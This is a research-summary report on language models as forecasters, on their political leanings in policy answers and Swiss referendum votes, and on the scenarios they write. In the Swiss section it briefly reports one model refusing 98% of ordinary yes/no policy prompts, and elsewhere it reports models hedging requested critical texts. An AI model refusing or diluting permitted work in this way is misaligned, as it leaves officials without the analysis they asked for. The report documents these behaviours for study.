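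A more recent comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that gives the same new questions to its own professional forecasters and to outside developers' bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, though a bot with web access may still find market prices elsewhere. Metaculus then scores a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer.

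The Metaculus results are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's, because people and bots answered identical questions at about the same time. They also undercut Good Judgment's statement in July that the professionals had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin". de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, now thinks they are close. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest that is open to people as well. (De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems.)

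### Search, news and subject

Few of the questions a city faces have a market price. Nobody is betting on whether one particular river will overtop its embankment, so a model that relies on prices would be of little help there. Dominus found that when ForecastBench's own basic models received no price, their typical Brier Index on market questions was 51.5%, barely better than answering 50% every time, compared with 68.1% when they received the price.

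A good search system can more than make up for a missing price. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, built a system at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model research a question separately. Another copy looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle these. The researchers tested versions of the system on 76 market questions from the original ForecastBench round:

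| Information used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.116 |
| Model with market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and market price | 0.075 |

On the full set of questions that superforecasters had answered, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, a difference too small to mean much. The same superforecasts scored 0.096 in the original study because ForecastBench gives the two question types equal weight, while Alur and colleagues average over every forecast, most of which concern dataset questions.

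The researchers then built a harder test of 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, leaving out sports and weather to focus on events that matter to policymakers. The system scored 0.1258 on this test, behind the market's 0.1106. Combining the two forecasts beat the market alone, which suggests that the system's forecasts contained information the market's lacked.

Alur and colleagues ran these tests on events that had already happened, so a search could turn up the answer. They blocked the largest prediction markets from the search results and estimated that about 1.65% of the remaining results still revealed later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends collecting forecasts before the events instead, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do. Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test, in which their system was highly competitive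 with the market.

More information doesn't always improve models' forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that giving models recent news articles didn't improve their scores, and Alur and colleagues found that a weak search system was hardly better than none. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 150 questions, 25 on each of six subjects, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts. News raised all four models' accuracy on finance but lowered three models' accuracy on entertainment, where DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% of answers correct to 40%.

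A government office could easily repeat some of these errors. A model without news correctly answered no when asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it answered yes, treating talk about a policy as if it were the policy. In another case, the news extracts led a model to confuse an academic programme called MATS with the Mid-America Trucking Show.

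Accuracy also depends on the subject of the question. Without news, the four models got between 84% and 88% of geopolitical questions right, but only 40% to 56% of those on finance. These figures are rough because each subject had only 25 questions, so a single answer changes the result by four percentage points. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used a much larger sample of 3,000 market questions and gave six models only the question. On events after the models' training, four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened, would have scored about 0.216.

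In that test, the subject made more difference than the choice among the four Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, whereas the four models' overall scores were within about 0.01 of each other. The newer Opus 4.6 did worst on geopolitics, at 0.229. That comparison rests on only 34 questions, but it gives officials a reason not to assume that a newer model will do better on a particular subject.

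Forecasts of AI progress matter to governments, but they have been unreliable. Alexander reports that the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems, that year, and AI did solve one. A single miss like this is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but repeated misses in the same direction are a reason to distrust the next forecast.

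### Questions that never get an answer

All of these tests compare forecasts with outcomes. Scenarios, such as the one in which two insurers have left the city by 2045, have no outcome to be compared with, so a model's forecasting record is little evidence of whether its scenarios are good.

A mayor choosing between options mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a flood would be if the city raised the embankment and how likely if it didn't. The city will either raise the embankment or not, so one of the two forecasts will never be scored. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around late 2025, and that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

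Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the city would raise the embankment only if scientists found that the river had become more dangerous. A forecaster could then truthfully say that floods are more likely if the city raises the embankment, because raising it would be a sign of danger. But the mayor wants to know how raising the embankment would affect flooding if the river's condition stayed the same.

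Alexander suggests that a model could get closer to this by making many conditional forecasts, such as one for a safe river with a higher embankment and another for a safe river without one. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for a machine. At least one company sells something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

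Researchers can occasionally check forecasts like these in the real world, for example when a government tries a policy in randomly chosen towns. The institute is using a strategy game, *Freeciv*, because players can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Results from a game may not apply to real cities, but they could show whether models can distinguish causes from warning signs.

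### Who chooses the questions?

An accuracy record covers only the questions somebody asked. ForecastBench has included questions about swimming records and chess ratings. Good Judgment complains that even some of the market questions could be answered from sports results or climate records, and says it takes its own topics from decision-makers. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so by the market's estimate they are already nearly settled.

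The organisers have good reasons for these choices, since a fair test needs many questions with clear answers that arrive soon. But those requirements favour things that somebody already measures. In the flooding city, organisers could easily score forecasts of the river's height or the value of insurance claims. They would find it much harder to score a forecast of how many tenants will have settled back into their neighbourhood two years after a flood, because the city probably doesn't keep that record. A model could forecast the river's height and the claims very accurately and still leave the tenants out of its briefing.

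Definitions can reflect judgments too. The question about riots in the Philippines relies on a conflict database whose staff decide which gatherings count as riots and which as protests. A model can accurately predict how many riots they will record, but that doesn't establish whether "riot" is the right word for a minister's briefing.

### Two forecasters with the same score

Equal accuracy doesn't make two forecasters equally useful. Suppose that Ana and Ben each forecast ten possible disasters. They always answer either 95% or 5%, and each of them is badly wrong once. Every good forecast scores 0.05² = 0.0025, and the bad one scores 0.95² = 0.9025. Both therefore have a Brier score of:

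(9 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 10 = 0.0925

Ana's mistake was giving a 5% chance to a flood that came, and Ben's was giving a 95% chance to one that didn't. If a missed flood does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, then by the warning formula the city should warn people whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. A city that followed Ana's forecasts would have given no warning before the flood, and would have suffered nine times as much harm as a city that followed Ben's and issued one needless warning.

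One mistake each is too little evidence to show who will do better next time. But if the pattern continued for years, Ana's errors would cost nine times as much as Ben's, while their Brier scores would stay equal. The city could discover this by counting missed disasters and false alarms separately. To rank Ana and Ben from those counts, it would still have to decide how bad each kind of error is.

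This matters for language models because some of their errors are systematic. Alur and colleagues found that models' forecasts are too close to 50%, for instance 60% when the true chance is about 85%, and they suspect that tuning on people's preferences is the cause. A model that turns a 4% chance into 12% would cause needless warnings in a city that issues them at 10%. If a city evacuates only above 80%, turning 85% into 60% would leave people in their homes. Alur and colleagues correct this with a formula that moves forecasts back towards 0% or 100%, but an official using an ordinary chatbot does not have that correction.

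Forecasts could also lean politically without much effect on the score. If the left and the right each win half of a series of elections, a forecaster who gives the left a 60% chance in every one will score 0.16 when the left wins and 0.36 when it loses, for an average of 0.26. A forecaster who always says 50% will score 0.25. The lean worsens the score by only 0.01, half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. An equally strong lean to the right would produce the same score.

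Li and colleagues report how accurate their six models were on political questions, but not whether the errors favoured one side. To find out, researchers could label each question by the side that would welcome a "yes", subtract the outcome from the forecast, and compare the average error for each side. Averages near zero for both would suggest that the model's errors don't favour either side. If the model overestimated the left's chances and underestimated the right's, the average would be positive for the left and negative for the right. The Brier score would almost entirely obscure this pattern because it squares each error, which removes the sign.

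## Do language models lean politically on policy questions?

Most language models lean somewhat to the left on political questions, but the size of the lean depends heavily on what researchers ask and how much room the models have to answer. In a Swiss test where models voted on real proposals, their positions moved to the political centre. Government offices also need to know about slants that have little to do with left and right, such as a preference for shelter over belonging in homelessness policy.

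### Thirty words

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an "anti-woke" chatbot. It was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much lower, at 7%. These percentages correspond to 30 answers per model, so one answer changes a model's figure by more than three percentage points.

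The newspaper told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. Few people who ask a chatbot about health care or taxes set such a word limit.

Some of the questions were also odd. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and the test treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject it. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, that it could strengthen the American economy, so its answer was scored as more balanced than the others.

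A critic of the test repeated it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and posted the results online. The critic first used the newspaper's instructions, then removed the word limit, then the remaining instructions, and finally the fringe questions. The table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*'s result | 80% | 43% |
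| Replication with the same instructions | about 80% | 38% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Without the fringe questions either | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit explains much of the original result, but for GPT-5.5 the other instructions mattered even more. The critic suspects that the effect came from a sentence telling the models not to give "the essay" a title, because people usually write essays to argue for one side. This is only a guess, since the differences between versions of that sentence were within the margin of error.

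The last step is harder to interpret because it changes the questions. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This is a sensible way to find live disputes, but the fall from 34% to 15.8% doesn't mean that the model answered any particular question better.

Counting the sides in an answer is also a crude measure of balance, because a model could present both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy. The critic had two newer models score the final set of answers more strictly, though whether models can judge this fairly is a separate problem. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, but only 21.1% lacked serious consideration of right-leaning arguments. They found some leftward preference in 29.5% of Claude's answers,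 all of which still included serious consideration of the other side. The judges also rated the overall position of each answer. They placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers at least slightly left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly on the left, and rated 81.1% of Claude's as even-handed.

So the newspaper exaggerated a real but mostly mild lean, and the lean differs a good deal between companies.

The word limit in the newspaper's test, though unrealistic, is closer to government work than to ordinary chat. A one-page briefing has room for both sides of an argument, but officials also ask for a two-line summary, one sentence per option in a table, or a recommendation for the top of the page, all about as short as the test's answers. If lack of room were the only problem, one-sided answers would lean left and right about equally often. In the test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 24 times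 and only right-leaning arguments once. A tight limit thus seems to bring out a preference that a longer answer would partly balance.

The replication compared a 30-word limit with no limit, so it can't show how long a text needs to be before the effect fades. Until somebody tests that, an official who needs two lines on a disputed policy would do well to ask for one line on each side.

### Voting in Swiss referendums

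Ministers usually ask about a particular bill, and a model's opinions on taxation in general may be a poor guide to how it would treat that bill. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year and the parties publish a recommendation on each one.

The first half of the study used Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in so that voters can compare them. It has 75 questions, such as whether the country should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, each with four possible answers from "yes" to "no". Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament.

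The answers of all 66 models placed them left of the parliamentary centre and close together. Their answers generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Neither the developer's country nor whether the model was open-source made a detectable difference.

The second half used 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave nine leading models the short summary from the government's official booklet, in German, and told them to answer only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight usable models.

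This time, five of the eight models agreed most with a centrist party, Die Mitte ("The Centre"). The models' average agreement with the Social Democrats had been 4 percentage points higher than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but was 22 points lower on the referendums. All eight models shifted towards the centre and right, though Claude still agreed most with the Green Liberals, a party slightly left of centre.

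Grok and Mistral rejected most of the 48 proposals, with Grok voting yes on 3 and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%, respectively. Both models showed a status quo preference, meaning a tendency to reject change whichever side proposes it.

A preference for the status quo can make a model look centrist even if it has no centrist opinions. Suppose a left-wing party recommends yes on 30 of 48 proposals and a centrist party recommends yes on 22. A model that always votes no will agree with the left-wing party on 18 proposals (38%) and with the centrist party on 26 (54%). Barmettler thinks something like this explains the shift, since Swiss left-wing parties support change more often than other parties. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but it fits the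 other six models less well, since they voted yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals.

Barmettler's broader explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they see the trade-offs in a specific bill. This may be right, but the study doesn't separate principles from bills very cleanly. One questionnaire item, a minimum wage of 4,000 francs, is already quite specific. The questionnaire prompts also included arguments for and against each proposal, while the referendum summaries in the main test did not. When Barmettler added the full booklet, most models kept their votes, though Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25%.

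The different answer formats are another difficulty. Barmettler scored agreement on the questionnaire by squaring the gap between two answers, with "yes" worth 100, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" 0. If a model answers "rather yes" and a politician "rather no", the gap is 50, and their agreement on that question is:

100 × (1 − 50²/100²) = 75%

On a ballot, the same mild disagreement becomes a yes against a no and counts as zero agreement. A noncommittal model therefore loses little agreement on the questionnaire but a lot in a referendum. Barmettler argues that this lowers agreement with every party but can't change which party a model agrees with most. Even so, a forced yes or no is unlike what an official would want from a draft, which can recommend a bill with amendments.

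The sample is also very small. Barmettler found no significant link between a model's position on the questionnaire and its votes, but with only eight models, only a very strong link would have shown up. The models' training data also probably included news coverage of many of these referendums, so memory may partly explain why GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 47 of the 48. Memory is a less convincing explanation for the shift between parties, because a referendum's result doesn't indicate which party to agree with.

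Some models voted differently depending on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes 65% of the time in German and 94% in Italian. A Swiss federal office that drafted in German and Italian could get opposite advice on the same bill from the same model.

### What models write when asked to draft

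Officials mostly ask models for text, which is harder to score than a vote. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 kinds of writing request, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. They combined each kind of request with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each issue, producing 2.49 million prompts. They ran about a quarter of these on eight models in November 2024 and had another model classify the stance of each text.

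The researchers counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts took the same position when the prompt was neutral. Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those its stance was clearly for or against rather than neutral. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, since the issues include domestic violence and white supremacy. The model was reliably neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it wrote with near-total approval about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide American voters.

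For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with the votes of Democrats and Republicans on a political quiz site. They subtracted the share against from the share in favour, which gives a scale from −1 to +1. The models were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On half of the issues, they were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models stood at about −0.5. (The quiz site's visitors are volunteers, so they may not represent either party well, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics.)

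These were mostly small models that have since been replaced, so the percentages are out of date. The test's second finding may hold for longer. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for a positive text, it consistently complied on 167 of the 212 issues, and when they asked for a negative text, on 197. It often mentioned the other side without being asked. The more favourably it wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to get a wholly critical text. An official who asks for the best case for a policy and then the best case against it may therefore get one confident argument and one hedged argument, and may conclude that the hedged case is weaker.

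Some researchers suspect that when models recognise a question as political, they give polite, neutral answers that don't reveal their values. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tries to avoid this with 20 role-play scenarios that become more demanding over four stages. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue. Next, crime falls, but the character gets an official warning for a minor infraction. Finally, the system wrongly flags the character as a suspect. At each stage, the model describes its character's thoughts and chooses what to do.

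Three models, including versions of Claude and Grok that were also being tested, then rated the responses on ten traits. The researchers associate five of these traits with the left, such as egalitarianism, and five with the right, such as respect for tradition. The combined score runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models leaned left, with averages between 14 and 39 depending on the analysis. Grok leaned right, with averages from −7.8 to −22.7, but the −7.8 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

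The left-leaning scores overstate how far left the models lean, because zero isn't the true middle of the scale. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a response written to be balanced, it scored +15.5. This is partly due to the choice of traits. "Nuanced pragmatism", which means weighing competing values and practical consequences, counts as left-wing, and "moral certainty" counts as right-wing. Claude scored 17.75 out of 20 for nuanced pragmatism. The midpoint of that 20-point scale is 10 and the trait's weight is 0.875, so this added 7.75 × 0.875, or about 6.8 points, which is about a quarter of Claude's total of 27.6.

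In the scenarios, pressure made the models more definite. On a scale from 0 to 5, their commitment to a position rose from 3.1 for a direct question to 4.75 at the stage with a deadline, while their political lean hardly changed. An official who writes "I need a firm answer by noon" may get a firmer answer, but that doesn't mean the model has better grounds for it.

The models in *PoliticsBench* were less uniform on particular policies than their values suggest. GPT supported a minimum wage of $25 an hour, while Claude and Grok opposed it. All eight would have let speakers with extreme views give a talk, and all leaned against teaching gender theory in elementary schools. This fits the Swiss result that left-leaning answers to general questions don't reliably lead to left-leaning decisions.

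Models' rankings also change from test to test. Grok was the furthest right in *PoliticsBench* but simply opposed change in the Swiss referendums. Yet when researchers asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers, both Democrats and Republicans rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The same people saw DeepSeek's models as roughly neutral, but DeepSeek was the second most one-sided in the *Washington Post*'s test. The tests used different versions of these models, which explains some of the disagreement. Still, a government office that picks a model because it was neutral on one test has little reason to expect neutrality on its own questions.

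### Slants that are not left or right

On homelessness policy, a model can differ from experts without taking a party's side. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote dilemmas, each with four policy options, for charities in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau, and South Bend, Indiana. Two local experts from each city except Macau ranked the policies for ten local dilemmas, and the researchers compared their rankings with those of GPT-4.1.

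GPT-4.1's first choice matched an expert's 50% of the time in Barcelona and South Bend and 55% in Johannesburg. Guessing among the four options would match 25% of the time. The two experts in each city agreed 50% of the time in Barcelona and Johannesburg but only 20% in South Bend. By this measure, GPT-4.1 was about as close to the experts as they were to each other. But each pair of experts ranked only ten local dilemmas, so one changed answer would move their agreement by ten percentage points.

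When the experts and GPT-4.1 disagreed, the experts tended to choose policies that help people plan their own lives or belong to a community, such as skills training and peer support. GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protect people from immediate physical danger. For people living in their cars in South Bend, for example, an expert preferred grants to turn spaces into stable rooms, while GPT-4.1 preferred a monitored car park. Both choices are defensible and neither is obviously left-wing or right-wing, but they rest on different value judgments about what homeless people need most.

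Le Coz and colleagues then tested some of these policies in a simulation of 80 people in Barcelona, and found that GPT-4.1's choices met people's needs slightly better than the expert's. This is weak evidence that the model chose better. The simulation covered two months, which favours a quick improvement in safety over training or friendship that takes a year to bring benefits. Another language model also translated each policy into changes in the simulated people's behaviour, so its assumptions affected the result.

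GPT-4.1 had also written most of the dilemmas, including the options. The experts could only rank those options, so the study can't show which policies they would have added. That would be useful to know for a government that asks a model for a list of options.

An official can learn to expect a slant like GPT-4.1's because it is consistent in direction. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and Farabi (2025) had models prioritise real people who needed homelessness services. The results were "extremely inconsistent" from one run to the next, between models, and with the official scoring systems. In such cases, an official who asks only once can't tell whether the answer reflects the model's usual priorities or just that run.

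Models also rate a policy differently depending on who supports it. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models rate two technical proposals, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, and changed only the country or bloc that supported them. GPT-5's average rating was 80.5 out of 100 when the supporter was the United States and 66.6 when it was China. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average was 85.0 for the United States and 36.2 for Russia.

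DeepSeek's ratings barely differed until Chupilkin asked it to justify them, when its average for proposals with Russian support fell from 81.0 to 47.8. Officials often ask for reasons because they hope to make a judgment more transparent, but here the request changed the judgment. Distrust of a Russian cyber platform may well be reasonable, but a minister who asked only for a rating of the design wouldn't know how much of it reflected Russia's support.

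Researchers in Denmark gave chatbots the answers of fictitious voters and asked which party each voter should support. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, the models' own positions were at or left of the centre, but the parties they over-recommended included both the socialist Red–Green Alliance and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never named the Conservatives or Venstre, another large centre-right party, as a first choice. This pattern would largely disappear in a single left–right score, because the errors on the two sides would partly cancel.

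### Where does the lean come from?

Training text is an obvious possible cause of political lean, and the best evidence for this concerns foreign policy. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputes, such as who is in the right over the Aegean islands. Translating the question changed the models' positions more than adding counterarguments or reversing the question did. Models tended to support the side whose language the researchers used, as one would expect if, for example, Greek text mostly takes the Greek side.

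Alali and colleagues also found that answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, while most other models' answers opposed it. This could come from Chinese training text or deliberate tuning, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Barmettler doubts that training text explains the general lean to the left, because Chinese and Western models gave very similar answers to the Swiss questionnaire. But the models could still share a lean that came from text, because developers in both places train on much of the same public internet, and some probably train on the output of other companies' models.

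Tuning on people's preferences is a better-supported explanation for the general lean. Barmettler cites research that found models near the political centre before tuning and further left afterwards. This shift can happen without anyone intending it. Röttger and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published rules told its models to "encourage fairness and kindness", which could lead a model to support same-sex marriage without any training on party politics. Other researchers found that models trained only to score true statements highly also ended up slightly left of centre.

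Khetan and Khetan found almost the same lean in a Qwen model that they describe as untuned (25.7) and in its tuned counterpart (26.1). This seems to be evidence against tuning as the cause of the lean. But the supposedly untuned model followed detailed role-play instructions, which models usually learn to do through tuning, so both models may have been tuned.

Companies can also steer a model deliberately. In the *Washington Post*'s test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, matching Elon Musk's public view, but leaned left on many other topics. The Decoder infers that somebody intervened. That is plausible, but the match with Musk's view is only circumstantial evidence.

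The critic who repeated the newspaper's test suggests that deference to experts also contributes. Models learn to rely on scientific journals, public health agencies and established newspapers, and on climate change, vaccines and tariffs those sources support positions that Americans now associate with Democrats. This explains the lean on some issues well, but it can't explain why models' answers favour gender-inclusive language or oppose the death penalty on moral grounds, because expertise doesn't settle either question.

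The same critic also suggests that models have stayed where they were while the American right moved. Before Donald Trump, most Republicans were proud of their support for free trade, and few questioned birthright citizenship. A model that repeats those once-bipartisan views now looks left-wing. Consistent with this, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted.

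A shift in the American centre can't be the main cause, though, because models also came out left of centre on the Swiss questionnaire, where Barmettler compared them with Swiss politicians, and at or left of centre in Denmark. A related explanation works better for the United States. Companies sell the same model in many countries, and conservatives in most rich countries accept public health care, so a position that is moderate by international standards can look left-wing to an American.

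On balance, the evidence suggests that the general lean comes mainly from tuning and that the differences between languages come mainly from training text. Expert consensus and changes in American politics explain why the lean is larger on some issues than on others. A more decisive test would be to tune separate copies of one untuned model on the preferences of people with different politics, then give all the copies the same policy questions.

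### Evidence that one side dislikes

Some answers that these tests count as slanted may be accurate. The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some of the newspaper's questions conflicts with scientific consensus, so a "balanced" answer would have to misrepresent the facts.

Suppose that one party in the flooding city denies that rainfall has increased, although the gauges show that it has. A briefing that reports the increase will please the other party, but that doesn't make it slanted. Giving equal space to the denial would make the briefing less accurate without making it more neutral. Rainfall measurements can't settle who should pay for the embankment, however. A model that always proposes that developers pay has a political slant, even if every figure in its briefing is right.

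One way to tell a factual claim from a value judgement is to ask whether better evidence could show that it is wrong. Evidence could in principle show whether executions deter murder, but not whether a murderer deserves to die. Hall, a researcher on the American survey, describes the death penalty as a topic on which people might agree about the basic facts and disagree about which values matter most. The defence that a model is only following the evidence can therefore justify its answer about deterrence, but not its answer about what a murderer deserves. It also does little to justify GPT-5.5's support for higher taxes on the wealthy, which depends partly on what people think is fair.

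Experts sometimes make value judgments in reaching their findings, for example when they decide how much evidence they need before calling a chemical safe. A model that defers to them adopts those judgments along with the findings.

Accurate reporting can also be selective. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to raise prices and do economic harm, but they can also keep a particular steelworks open for a few more years. A minister's briefing that mentions only the prices is accurate, but it leaves out why people in the steel town would want the tariff.

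## What kinds of futures do language models write?

Scenarios can favour a policy without recommending it. If the river floods in all four stories a model writes about a city's future, an embankment looks wise in all of them, and nobody discusses what the city would do in a long drought. Researchers have tested generated scenarios much less than generated forecasts. In the tests so far, models wrote fluent and plausible futures but repeated the same few themes.

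### How planners build a set of scenarios

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In the early 1970s its planners wrote scenarios that ranged from oil producers restricting supply to continued growth with no crisis. When an embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that kind. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses this case to explain how a scenario exercise normally works.

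For the flooding city, planners would first list factors that could shape its future, such as rainfall, insurance, government grants, house building, migration and trust in the council. They would then choose a few as "drivers", often the two they consider most uncertain. If they chose rainfall and insurance, they would combine heavy or moderate rainfall with available or withdrawn insurance to get four futures. Finally, they would write a story for each future about how the city got there from today.

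The choice of drivers matters most. Six factors make 15 possible pairs, and each gives a different set of four futures. Planners who pair rainfall with insurance will get two futures in which nobody can insure a riverside home, while those who pair it with government grants may get none. In that case, the mayor will never ask what the city would do without insurers.

Planners judge a scenario by whether it could happen, whether its parts fit together, whether it is relevant to the decision, and whether it challenges what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, so that they aren't variations on one future. Some of these tests depend on the reader. For example, a future in which a new embankment pushes up rents might surprise the mayor but not the tenants.

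An official who types "Write four scenarios for the city in 2045" leaves all of these choices to the model, including who acts in each story and whether it ends well. The OECD's guide at least splits the work into seven prompts, so the user can correct each reply.

Human workshops have weaknesses too. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, they usually produce only three to five stories, and participants may be drawn to the futures that feel most familiar. Their own program, which uses no language model, searches every sequence of events that a set of written rules allows. They tested it on war among six countries, which form 15 pairs, starting from the situation in January 2021 and allowing up to five events. The program found eight distinct outcomes. Five of the 15 pairs went to war in at least one outcome, including all three pairs that had actually gone to war by January 2026.

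That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers published their rules after those wars had begun, and the wars could have influenced them. The program also relies on people to decide which events are possible and what each country wants. But those decisions are written down as rules that a critic can read and change, whereas a chatbot's reply contains similar assumptions about what countries want without listing them.

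### Similar, repetitive and sometimes gloomy

Most long-term scenarios about sustainability fall into six familiar types, from business as usual to global sustainable development. Carlsen (2024) looked for ways to get beyond these types in *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, a brief from the Stockholm Environment Institute. In an early test of whether a chatbot could recognise a varied set of scenarios, Carlsen had ChatGPT 3.5 compare the five "Shared Socioeconomic Pathways", climate researchers' standard stories about the world up to 2100. Carlsen then checked its answers against a numerical method that measures how far apart two scenarios are.

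ChatGPT grouped pathways 2 and 4, which were also the closest pair by the numerical method, at a distance of 2.2. It also grouped pathway 1 with pathway 5, although by the numerical method pathway 1 was slightly closer to pathway 2 (3.7) than to pathway 5 (3.9). Carlsen considered this a relatively good performance for less than 15 minutes' work.

More worryingly, ChatGPT said pathways 1 and 5 both focus on sustainable development, but pathway 5 is a future of rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. A planner who trusted the comparison might drop one of them as a near-duplicate. The test is also weak evidence of how language models write scenarios, since ChatGPT only compared existing ones, and its training data probably included discussions of them.

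*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) compared scenarios about Europe written by people and by language models. Kozachek collected 1,080 scenarios from 238 reports, mostly by public institutions, and condensed each to about a sentence. Three OpenAI models then wrote sentences on the same 12 subjects for years between 2030 and 2050. The 42 experts who judged a sample without knowing the sources could not reliably tell which sentences were human. They judged the human sentences to be machine-written nearly twice as often as human-written, and were more likely to think that GPT-4's were human. Condensing the reports may have made the human sentences sound mechanical, and a single sentence gives an expert little evidence to judge by.

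The models' sentences were less varied than the human ones. Across 1,080 scenarios, the human set contained 4,002 different words and GPT-4's contained 2,261. The models' scenarios also differed little between years. GPT-3.5 wrote exactly the same sentence about hydrogen transforming industry for 2030, 2040 and 2050. GPT-4 changed little more than the adjective, calling hydrogen "mainstream" in 2030, "vital" in 2040 and "integral" in 2050. A 2050 scenario that repeats the 2030 one gives a city deciding whether to plan for 20 years or 50 no reason to choose the longer period. These models are old, and current ones may do better. An official can check by asking a current model for the same scenario set in three different years.

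In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) used newer models to anticipate the effects of four AI products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for arranging assisted dying. They followed a planning method called the Futures Wheel, in which participants list the consequences of an event, then the consequences of each consequence. In the flooding city, for example, insurers might leave, which would lower house prices, which would reduce the city's tax revenue. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini worked through three rounds of this, and the researchers repeated the exercise 30 times for each product.

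In a pilot run, more than 90% of the consequences in the third round were harms. To get a better balance, Fröhling and colleagues gave each of the six copies of the model an attitude, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". The pessimistic copies then listed mostly harms, and the optimistic ones listed more benefits. The balance of harms and benefits in the final list therefore depended heavily on which attitudes the researchers assigned.

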